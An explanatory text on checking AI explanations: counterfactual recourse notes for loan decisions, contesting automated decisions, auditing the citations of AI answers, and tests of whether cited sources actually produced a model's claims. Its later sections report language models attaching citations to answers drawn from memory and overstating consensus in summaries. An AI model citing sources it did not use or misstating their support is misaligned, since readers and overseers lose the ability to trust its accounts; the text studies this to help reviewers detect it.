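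Wachter and colleagues defended the simpler approach partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. They also argued that a person checking a file for mistakes doesn't need one. That seems right, because correcting a mistyped salary doesn't change the applicant's account balance. The independence assumption does more harm when the applicant uses the note to plan the next two years. The bank can reduce that harm without a full causal model by also testing the changes that most often accompany the recommended one.

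### When the applicant returns two years later

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so she will have the extra $10,000 at 34.

The bank's note concerns a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. When she reapplies, she will be 34 and earn $55,000, and the note guarantees nothing about that combination. She is relying on assumptions about the model that Günther and colleagues state precisely. In the table, x₀ is her original data, x_C is the counterfactual, and the bank approves anyone whose score f is at least t.

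| Property | What the applicant assumes | Formal condition | Is it enough to make the note informative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Saving more than $14,000 won't hurt | f(x_C + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ is one unit of feature j | No |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still works if her age and income change somewhat | f(x) ≥ t for every x in a box around x_C | Yes |
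| Stability around the input | The same change would work for similar applicants | f(x) < t and f(x + x_C − x₀) ≥ t for every x in a box around x₀ | Yes |

As with SHAP, an explanation is "informative" if it reduces the complexity of the models that the bank might be using. Günther and colleagues prove their results for continuous models with outputs between 0 and 1. A note without either kind of stability fixes the output at a single point, and a continuous model can pass through that point and still fit any pattern elsewhere. Monotonicity in one feature fixes only the outputs along a line. Real applicants almost never lie exactly on that line, so the model can still give them any outputs. A box has volume, so some applicants will fall inside it, and the note then fixes their outcomes.

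Even a tiny box makes a note informative, but the applicant needs one large enough for her plan. If the bank finds that it would approve everyone aged 30 to 40 with an income above $45,000 and a balance above $13,000, she is safe as long as her other details don't change, but she would not be safe if the box ended at age 33. Stability around the input can also make her safe if the box around her original data includes 34-year-olds with an income of $55,000 and a balance of $4,000.

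Monotonicity can fail in surprising ways. On another of the paper's cards, a person with a bachelor's degree can change a prediction of low income by getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. The change holds only if her education doesn't go beyond a master's, so a doctorate could undo it.

#### The loan card

Günther and colleagues built their loan card from the South German Credit data, which records borrowers' finances and credit risk. Their model was a decision tree, and the DiCE software found the counterfactual. The applicant has no savings, and the card advises him or her to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutsche Marks. It adds the following information:

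- The advice remains valid if the savings exceed 100 marks, but only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
- Housing and other loans don't affect the prediction.
- A new job, a change in the number of dependants or other changes may alter the decision.
- Applicants under 26.5 who have no checking account and savings below 100 marks get the same refusal and the same advice.

The warning about checking accounts is probably the most useful part, because hardly anyone would guess that opening one could cost them the loan.

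These limits are easy to calculate for a decision tree. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, and the conditions along the path, such as "savings above 100", define a box in which every applicant gets the same result. The box containing the counterfactual, where applicants are approved, is the first region of stability. To find the region of stability around the input, the software takes the box containing the original application and keeps the part from which the recommended change leads into the approving box.

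The warning about jobs and dependants could be more specific, since the tree's conditions determine which of those changes matter. Other types of model don't come with ready-made boxes, so a bank would have to look for stable regions another way. The card also describes only the current model, which the bank may replace before the applicant has saved anything.

### When the bank updates its model

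*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) studies whether advice still works after a model is updated. The usual safeguard is a robust note, which recommends the smallest change that has at least a given probability of acceptance under a randomly chosen updated model.

Suppose the bank could replace its model with any of five equally accurate successors, which would approve the applicant at balances of $12,000, $13,000, $14,000, $15,000 and $18,000. The $14,000 originally advised would still be enough under three of them. The bank would have to ask for $15,000 to cover four and $18,000 to cover all five, so the applicant would need a larger balance because the bank is free to choose any of these models.

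Ganesh and colleagues show that robust notes also affect groups differently. A note is most likely to remain valid under a later model if it points to a region of the data where approved applicants greatly outnumber refused ones, and such regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves. If most approved borrowers are salaried, for example, the safest advice for a self-employed applicant might be to get a salaried job. They support this with 7,020 experimental runs on 39 datasets, issuing notes under one model and testing them on models trained on later data.

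They propose that the organisation share the burden by choosing a new model under which earlier advice still holds. If the bank draws two of the five models at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one more favourable to the applicant, the $14,000 note remains valid with a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The bank loses no accuracy, and the applicant doesn't have to save more than she was told to. The choice is harder with thousands of applicants, because a model that keeps one person's note valid may invalidate another's.

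Some models change continuously. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) repeatedly updated models on artificial data whose patterns shifted gradually. Notes that were valid at the start quickly stopped working, including those designed to survive a limited update. Their software repairs a note by testing the current model on nearby inputs and moving the recommendation towards approval, while keeping it close to the applicant's original data. About 99% of the maintained notes were valid at the end. However, a repair can change what the applicant has to do. If she learns after a year of saving that she now needs $16,000, that is better than finding out when she reapplies, but she still doesn't get what the bank led her to expect.

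Applicants can also cause the change themselves. If many of them borrow from relatives to raise their balances before reapplying, a high balance may no longer predict repayment, and a model trained on their records may give it less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls a method of giving advice performatively valid if the updated model still accepts everyone the original model would have accepted after following the advice, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed it.

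A reviewer can test old notes against every proposed update before the bank adopts it. The simplest way to protect the applicant would be for the bank to promise in writing to honour the advice until a stated date.

### Editing a language model's prompt or sources

The same idea applies to text. The doctor can delete "on warfarin" from the question about ibuprofen and see whether the language model still advises against the drug. A reviewer can also test provenance by editing the retrieved guideline, such as by changing a figure in it. Wachter and colleagues describe a precedent from 2013, in which Martens and Provost removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult".

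Text has no obvious equivalent of the MAD-weighted distance. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. The reviewer therefore must choose the edits, usually by asking which facts the answer should depend on.

One edit proves little, partly because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose it advises against ibuprofen in 90% of runs, and a certain edit has no effect at all. If the reviewer runs each version once, the two answers will still differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. Repeating both versions solves this problem but not the next one. Imagine that the patient's record, which is also in the prompt, mentions regular clotting tests, and that 50 runs of each version give these results:

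| Version of the prompt | Runs advising against ibuprofen |
|---|---|
| Original | 45 of 50 |
| "On warfarin" deleted | 44 of 50 |
| Clotting tests deleted | 45 of 50 |
| Both deleted | 11 of 50 |
| Reworded with the same meaning | 44 of 50 |

Either the mention of warfarin or the clotting tests was enough for the model to infer that the patient was taking a blood thinner. Trying only the first deletion would therefore wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on warfarin. The reworded version is a control, since a large change there would mean that the model was reacting to phrasing.

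A change in the answer can also mislead. Deleting a sentence shortens the prompt and may leave a later "this drug" referring to something else. Replacing warfarin with paracetamol keeps the sentence intact but introduces a new fact. The reviewer should try several edits that remove the same fact in different ways and trust the result only if it is consistent across them. Even then, the result shows only that the answer depends on the fact in this prompt, not that the model reasons about bleeding as a pharmacologist would.

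### Using a counterfactual to contest a decision

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people challenge decisions as well as adapt to them. In August 2026, Huang and Grote were much more doubtful. They define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, a lower bar than overturning the decision.

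Recourse and contestation need different counterfactuals. An applicant who wants recourse accepts the decision and looks for something she can change, such as her savings. If she contests the decision, she looks for something that should never have counted, such as her race, which she usually can't change. The organisation also has less reason to help her contest it, because an error could damage its reputation or make it liable. A single note is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

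Huang and Grote test their view on three kinds of complaint, the first of which is discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get interviews for low-skill service jobs after employers screened applicants with personality tests. To contest the rejections, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his result reflected his illness and that the illness was irrelevant to the work. No counterfactual could establish either point. Reports from his previous jobs could help, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have none.

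Ruling out discrimination requires checking many counterfactuals. An employer's model might still reject a black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five such characteristics there are 31 combinations to check, even if each has only one alternative value. Huang and Grote argue that any of these counterfactuals should be grounds for complaint, even if it isn't the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. This method also misses proxies such as postcodes, because a reviewer can't change the applicant's race in a model that has no field for it.

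In their next case, a hospital's model is accurate in general but wrong about one person. It predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he wouldn't be if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, provided he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

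Finally, Aisha's bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts. A note saying she would qualify with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain level would alert her to the error if she knew her ratio was already lower. But the bank might send her a note about her savings instead. Huang and Grote point out that showing her the data on file is easier and catches every such error. They are right that a note is a poor substitute for the file, although it can still show her which entries to check first.

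As a remedy, Huang and Grote propose letting people put their own counterfactuals to the model. Behm could ask about the personality test without waiting for the employer to mention it. This makes explanation hacking harder and uses knowledge that only he has. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers would let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. People would also need help deciding what to ask, just as a patient with a headache may not realise which habits matter until a doctor asks. Huang and Grote therefore suggest case workers with legal and statistical knowledge, and admit that this removes much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive. If Behm had only ten questions, a good case worker would tell him to use one on the personality test and none on whether a PhD would have got him the job.

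## Source references: whether the source exists, supports the statement and suits the question

A source reference is a citation or link attached to a statement in an output. Unlike feature attributions and counterfactual notes, it lets a reader check the statement without access to the model. The doctor who asked about ibuprofen can open the guideline and read its advice on warfarin.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action. The paper argues that the usual display of links often establishes only that the source exists. It is conceptual and reports no data, but several audits have measured how often citations fail on each of the three questions.

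### The steps of a citation check

A reviewer can check an answer's references in five steps:

1. Split the answer into separate statements.
2. Open each source and confirm that it exists and is the document and version meant.
3. Find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the statement fully, partly or not at all.
4. Judge whether this kind of source suits the question.
5. List the factual statements that have no source.

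The review starts by splitting sentences that make several claims, because a source may support only some of those claims. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues that existing methods neglect this in long medical answers, where each claim needs its own check.

The second step finds dead links. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes CITETRACE, a large dataset of AI citations. Depending on the model, between 2% and 16% of citations led to pages that were no longer available. One pointed to a US national climate assessment on a government site that had closed months earlier. The assessment was real, so a reviewer who finds a dead link should look for the document elsewhere before concluding that the model invented it.

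A working link can lead to the wrong document. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbot answers about Peyronie's disease, has a separate category for links to a source that differs from the one named but still contains the information. The version can be wrong too. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found that a quotation an AI tool had attributed to a published article came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. For a medical guideline, the reviewer should also note when the tool retrieved the page, since the advice may have changed.

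For the third step, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) uses a test from earlier research. A statement passes if an ordinary reader would agree with it after "According to the cited pages" is added to the front. A true statement can fail this test. In one CITETRACE example, a model correctly described the structure of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that didn't contain the details.

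Whether a source is suitable depends on the intended use. For health information, Peng and Feng suggest looking at the study design, the date, the population and the authority of the institution.

Liu and colleagues apply the last step strictly. They expect a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another. A reviewer can choose a looser rule but should write it down before counting.

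A source can exist, support the statement and suit the question even if the model never used it to write the statement. Determining whether the model used the source requires a separate test of provenance.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures summarise the results of the check:

- citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need a source
- citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

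Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a citation that supports only part of a statement counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone.

Suppose the language model gives the doctor four statements and cites three sources, A, B and C:

| Statement | Cited | What the sources contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
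| Ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in patients on warfarin | A, B | A confirms it; B is only about aspirin | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Paracetamol is safer, but regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect | A, C | A supports the first half, C the second | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A week of regular paracetamol needs no extra blood test | C | C recommends a test | No | 0 of 1 |
| Ibuprofen gel is best avoided too | None | – | No | – |

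Recall is 2/4 = 50% and precision is 3/5 = 60%. Liu and colleagues also combine them into a single score, the harmonic mean:

F₁ = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55

These figures depend on how the reviewer splits the answer into statements. If the reviewer divides the second statement in two, there are five statements, three of them supported, and recall rises to 60%. Liu and colleagues treated each sentence as one statement, so a reviewer who uses smaller units can't compare results directly with theirs.

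Neither measure reflects how harmful a mistake is. The third statement contradicts its source and could endanger the patient, yet it lowers recall by the same amount as the missing source for ibuprofen gel. If the model had left out the third statement's citation, precision would have risen to 75% even though the answer still contained the same dangerous advice. A reviewer should therefore report contradictions separately.

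### Automatic support checking

Checking citations by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the third step. Direct quotations are the easiest to check, because a script can search for them in the source. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three AI tools for a quotation and its page number from each of 102 articles. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code was accurate, but 7 of the 101 from NotebookLM had altered wording. But most statements paraphrase their sources, and a text search can't test a paraphrase.

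An entailment model can check whether a source supports a statement. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) joins the passages cited for a statement to form the premise, uses the statement as the hypothesis, and deletes the statement if the premise doesn't imply it. Joining the passages matters for the statement about paracetamol, which neither A nor C implies alone. Qian and colleagues note that entailment models have trouble with statements that need several sources.

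After these checks, a language model rewrites the statements that passed into a readable answer. It has instructions to preserve their meaning, but rewriting can introduce errors, so a reviewer should test the final text.

The other approach is to use a language model as the judge, giving it the statement, the text of the source and written definitions of the possible verdicts. It can make finer distinctions than an entailment model, such as between a claim the source doesn't mention and one the answer exaggerates.

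#### How far automatic checkers agree with people

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Seo and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o mini, with the majority verdict of three people on 200 citations. The judge and the majority agreed on 90.5%. Chance would have produced agreement on about 33%, so kappa is (0.905 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.86. Seo and colleagues give a kappa of 0.525 for the entailment model in ALCE, an earlier benchmark for citations. The two kappas come from different data, so they don't prove that language models are the better checkers.

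*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The doctors agreed with each other less often, according to *Generating Medical Errors*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4 because it was measured against the doctors' consensus, which smooths out individual mistakes.

Even a good judge can misestimate how often a tool's sources fail to support its statements. Suppose 10% of the statements are unsupported, and the judge classifies 90% of both the supported and the unsupported ones correctly. Out of 1,000 statements, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsupported ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 supported ones. The reported failure rate is therefore 18% instead of 10%, and half of the flags are wrong. A reviewer should check a sample of both the flagged and the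 approved statements by hand.

### Earlier audits

In an early audit of AI search in February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Engines whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have lower citation precision, perhaps because text copied from a page is easy to support but less relevant to the question. This pattern is only suggestive because the audit covered just four engines.

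SourceCheckup applied the same idea to medicine. The software generates a question from a medical reference text, puts it to a language model, splits the answer into statements and has GPT-4 compare each statement with its sources. The first version of the study, from 2024, tested five models on 1,200 questions. The final version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* by Wu, Wu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Communications* in April 2025. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues' summary, sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses from seven models. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its individual statements.

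Both audits describe products that have since changed or disappeared. They also left out the fourth step, so a citation could pass whether it led to a medical journal or a supplement seller.

### CITETRACE

Seo and colleagues added that step in CITETRACE, released in May 2026. They took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, covering topics such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put every question to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, all with web search. The prompt gave no instructions about citations. The 112,000 responses contained about 1.27 million citations. The researchers removed those with pages they couldn't retrieve or text they couldn't evaluate, which left 761,495.

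GPT-4o mini classified each citation, which then received three scores from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure.

- *Alignment* compares the purpose of the source with the kind of question. A promotional page cited for a factual question scores 1. The failure rate was 5.1%.
- *Suitability* depends on the subject of the source and the type of publisher. The failure rate was 27.1%.
- *Fidelity* compares the cited text with the source. The failure rate was 30.6%.

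Of the citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity, another 19.8% failed only on suitability and 2.2% failed only on alignment, so at least 52.6% failed on one or more of these scores. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of the evaluated responses had at least one failing citation.

The fidelity scale shows what the 30.6% leaves out:

| Score | Relation between statement and source | Share | Counts as a failure |
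|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The source supports the statement | 61.2% | No |
| 4 | The statement is more certain or more general than the source | 7.1% | No |
| 3 | The source argues the opposite | 1.1% | No |
| 2 | The source has related content, but about something else | 6.1% | Yes |
| 1 | The claim doesn't appear in the source | 24.5% | Yes |

Seo and colleagues count only scores of 1 and 2 as failures, because in those cases a reader can't confirm the claim from the source. This lets a citation pass even when its source argues the opposite, which a doctor would hardly want. If only full support counts as a pass, the failure rate is 38.8%.

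Suitability scores come from a fixed table of ten subjects and six types of publisher. Three of its rows are:

| Subject of the source | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Programming forums score highly because developers test and correct each other's code there. Ten specialists per subject rated the scores independently, and their consensus was always less than two points from the table's scores. Of the sources on medicine, law and finance, 38.3% were unsuitable, compared with 21.1% of those on other subjects.

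#### The trade-off between fidelity and suitability

Models that reported their sources faithfully tended to choose worse sources:

| Provider | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

In one example, Anthropic's Claude Haiku's answer to a question about exercising after giving blood matched its source almost word for word, but the source was a fitness app's blog. OpenAI's GPT-5 drew 42% of its citations from official bodies and only 5% from blogs, yet its fidelity failure rate was 42.3%.

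The pattern may come from the search systems behind the models. Models from the same provider usually had similar results, and Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variance in the models' average scores to the provider. But the model explains less than a tenth of the variation between individual citations, so a hospital would still need to check citations even if it picked a good provider. The pattern also doesn't prove that better fidelity makes suitability worse, since it rests on only five providers whose systems differ in many ways.

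A correct answer can also come with poor references. All ten models gave the correct answer that ordinary fish oil contains very little vitamin A. Every source the two Anthropic models cited supported the claim it was cited for, but Google's and Perplexity's models had fidelity failure rates of 80% to 100%.

#### Limits of the judge and of the pages

One of the paper's own examples raises doubts about the judge. GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the claim that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The judge gave this the lowest fidelity score because the figure isn't on the page. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

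1 − 0.921/146.6 = 99.4%

The figure follows from the source, and a reader could confirm it in seconds. One case can't show how often this happens, but if it is common, the 30.6% is too high, particularly for models that calculate or combine information rather than copy it.

Seo and colleagues also used different methods to extract the text they checked. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, which may include a sentence that the citation wasn't meant to support. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text". If this field often contains words from the source instead of the answer, as the blood-donation example suggests it might, Anthropic's fidelity scores are too good. This wouldn't explain the whole trade-off between fidelity and suitability, which also appears among models with the same extraction method. Perplexity's reasoning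 model failed on fidelity for 18% of citations and on suitability for 31%, while GPT-5 failed on fidelity for 42% and on suitability for 8%.

The researchers could retrieve only 58% of the distinct pages, which accounted for 63% of the citations. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because forums and blogs, which are more often unsuitable, were especially likely to block their software. But PDFs made up about a quarter of the citations they couldn't retrieve, and many were research papers or official documents. Leaving these out makes suitability look worse, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 27.1%.

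The suitability score uses the subject of the source and ignores the subject of the question. If a model answers a medical question from a lifestyle blog and the judge classifies the blog as "everyday life", the citation scores 4. The table also doesn't distinguish a current guideline from an obsolete one by the same official body. The table is useful for comparing large numbers of citations, but a reviewer checking a single answer should read the cited page.

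### Failures specific to summaries

A summary can cite every source correctly and still misrepresent what the sources say. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested this with the 102 articles from a published review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. In mid-2026, they gave the articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM and asked each for a summary on ten themes. Two experts scored the summaries without knowing which tool had written them. The test was small and covered one topic, and one of the experts had led the original review, but the experts knew the literature well enough to notice omissions.

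#### Dropped qualifiers

Summaries often omit the words that limit a claim. The prompt included an instruction not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, yet one summary described an "absolute consensus". All three tools described agreement among researchers with more confidence than the articles justified.

In the medical case, a study might find more bleeding among patients over 75 who took ibuprofen with warfarin for at least a week. Summarizing this as "ibuprofen causes bleeding in patients on warfarin" omits the age group and duration, and turns an association into a cause. A reviewer can catch such errors by checking whether the summary keeps the study's population, dose, period and qualifiers such as "may".

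#### Omissions

Citation precision and recall can't detect omissions because they only check what the summary contains. An answer with one well-supported sentence scores 100% on both, even if it omits the source's main warning. For example, the experts noticed that none of the three summaries mentioned that Spain lies on the path of air from Africa, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from.

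A tool can also miss articles before it starts writing. In a separate test, five tools searched for the 102 articles. The best found 42, and together they found 57. When the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex found 82 articles, up from 42, and Claude Code found 79, up from 15. A reviewer therefore needs to know which databases a tool could open. To test the summary, the reviewer can list the points that matter for the intended use before reading it, then look for each one. For the doctor, the list might include the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines.

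#### Several sources with one origin

Three links under a statement are not necessarily three separate pieces of evidence, because the pages may all repeat the same study. They may also repeat the same mistake. One of the summaries described the Spanish plume as warm and moist. That statement would have passed a check of whether the sources support it, because several of the articles say the same thing. In the original definition from 1968, however, the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

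Asking a second AI tool may not help. Peng and Feng warn that different tools can draw on the same sources, although they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence of how often this happens with health questions. The reviewer should trace each source back to the data it relies on. If a hospital's website, a news article and a pharmacy's blog all cite the same trial of warfarin and ibuprofen, the reviewer should count them as one piece of evidence and read the trial.

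## Provenance: whether the output came from the source shown

The guideline linked under the medical answer can support it even if the model wrote the answer from what it learned in training. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to generate the statement. The citation audits measured only corroboration.

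A source can also cause a statement that it doesn't support. Suppose the guideline warns against ibuprofen, and the model misreads this as a warning against paracetamol. A support check shows that the guideline doesn't back the answer, while a provenance check leads the reviewer to the sentence the model misread.

### When support is enough

Support is enough for a doctor who opens the guideline, reads the warning and bases the prescription on it, because the guideline is just as good a reason to avoid ibuprofen no matter how the model reached its answer.

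Provenance matters more when people rely on the link without reading the page, or want to know how the system will behave next time:

- A doctor in a hurry may take the link as a sign that the model used the current guideline. An answer from memory may repeat older advice.
- A hospital that updates its guideline expects the answers to change. If they come from memory, doctors may get the old advice with a link to the new document.
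- A developer who traces an error to a misleading passage can correct the passage. Correcting it does nothing if the error came from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go further in *Cited but Unused* and argue that a passage can't confirm a claim it didn't produce, even if the two agree. That seems too strong, since a clinical trial is evidence about bleeding whether or not the model read it. But a model that answers first and then looks for a page to support its answer may pass over pages that contradict it, so the doctor shouldn't treat the link as an independent second opinion.

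### Post-rationalised citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document was among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A post-rationalised citation fails the third condition. Suppose a model with the answer "Berlin" in memory receives a document that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. It may cite the document because it matches that answer. The output would look the same if the model had learned the answer from the document. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can't be faithful. Citations may be faithful when a system retrieves documents first and cites them while answering.

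Wallat and colleagues tested a system of the second type, Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained by its developer to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it questions from real users with five Wikipedia passages each, and took short statements of two to four tokens (words or parts of words) from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin". They added each statement to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. If the model cites passages for their content, a few stray words at the end of a passage should not cause it to cite that passage.

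The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated document, in 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and in 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The test was designed to provoke this behaviour, so the results don't mean that 57% of citations in ordinary answers are post-rationalised.

### The missing control

The altered passages might have attracted some citations even without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they left the words out:

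attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, by taking four words from the model's own answer and adding them to a passage. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

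The control made little difference in two versions of the test and reversed the result of a third. These are the figures for the dataset that Wallat and colleagues had also used:

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant but not cited before | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 points |
| From an unrelated question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 points |
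| Already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |

The last row counts a citation anywhere in the answer. By design, the model had already cited all these passages, so the 84.1% gives no information about the added words. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the original statement, the attributable rate was +13.0 points. Wallat and colleagues appear to have matched citations to statements. Their 55% would be misleading if they had counted citations anywhere in the answer.

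The rates for relevant but uncited passages were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets drawn from Wikipedia, but 2.9% on one drawn from web pages. A rate measured on one collection of documents may therefore not apply to another.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had built from the same model by rewarding it for correct answers. None of them cited more faithfully. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because the rewards didn't depend on whether a citation pointed to the passage the agent had used.

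Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may simply be following the instruction to cite the passages, since the altered passage does contain the added words. Their test also can't show where an answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and attached the wrong number the second time.

### How one model attaches citations

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model. They asked each question twice, once with a passage that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant passage of the same structure. After the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop.

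They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, one component of the model at a time, to see which components affected this preference:

score = (preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant passage) / (preference with the relevant passage − preference with the irrelevant passage)

Suppose the preference is +3 with the relevant passage and −5 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component from the first run into the second raises the preference to −1, the score is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.5, so that component restores half of the tendency to cite.

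The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the signals at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. This suggests the model cites partly because a name in the question also appears in the passage. The signals at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. If other models work this way, one could cite a passage about warfarin and ibuprofen in children when answering a question about an adult.

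When van Dort and Heuss amplified the relevant components by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared and the answers hardly changed. A developer may therefore be able to make a model cite more without making it rely more on its sources. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can be a separate process that runs in parallel with answering. However, they did not map how the model produces its answers, so the separation is an inference. They also studied only one model, and most of their analysis used a single passage at a time.

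### Replacing a value and asking again

Abbas and colleagues tested where the answer came from, in four steps:

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages, and find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace the value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, count the claim as coming from memory. Discard most of the remaining cases.

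For example, when the passages were edited to give 1952 as the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the model still wrote 1977, the correct year, and cited three of the passages. In another case, it gave a false answer that was faithful to its source, reporting that the first iPhone came out in 1967 because the edited passages contained that year.

They put 800 questions to each of six open models:

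| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | Of those, with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims that came from memory, about as often as to the other claims. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing from a citation about whether the model used the passages.

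#### Why the support check failed

Abbas and colleagues also tried using an entailment model, which checks whether a source supports a statement, to detect claims made from memory. It did no better than chance on any of the six models, and three other entailment models did no better. Abbas and colleagues say this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer.

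This explanation makes sense for ordinary use but doesn't fit the experiment. The researchers had removed the correct value from every passage, so the passages contradicted the claims the model made from memory. For the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims made from memory, compared with 96.5% of the other cited claims. The entailment models failed because they didn't detect a wrong date, although searching the passage for the year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

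In ordinary use, the passages usually agree with what the model has in memory. Even a perfect support check would then pass both the claims the model took from the passages and those it recalled from memory, because the passages support both.

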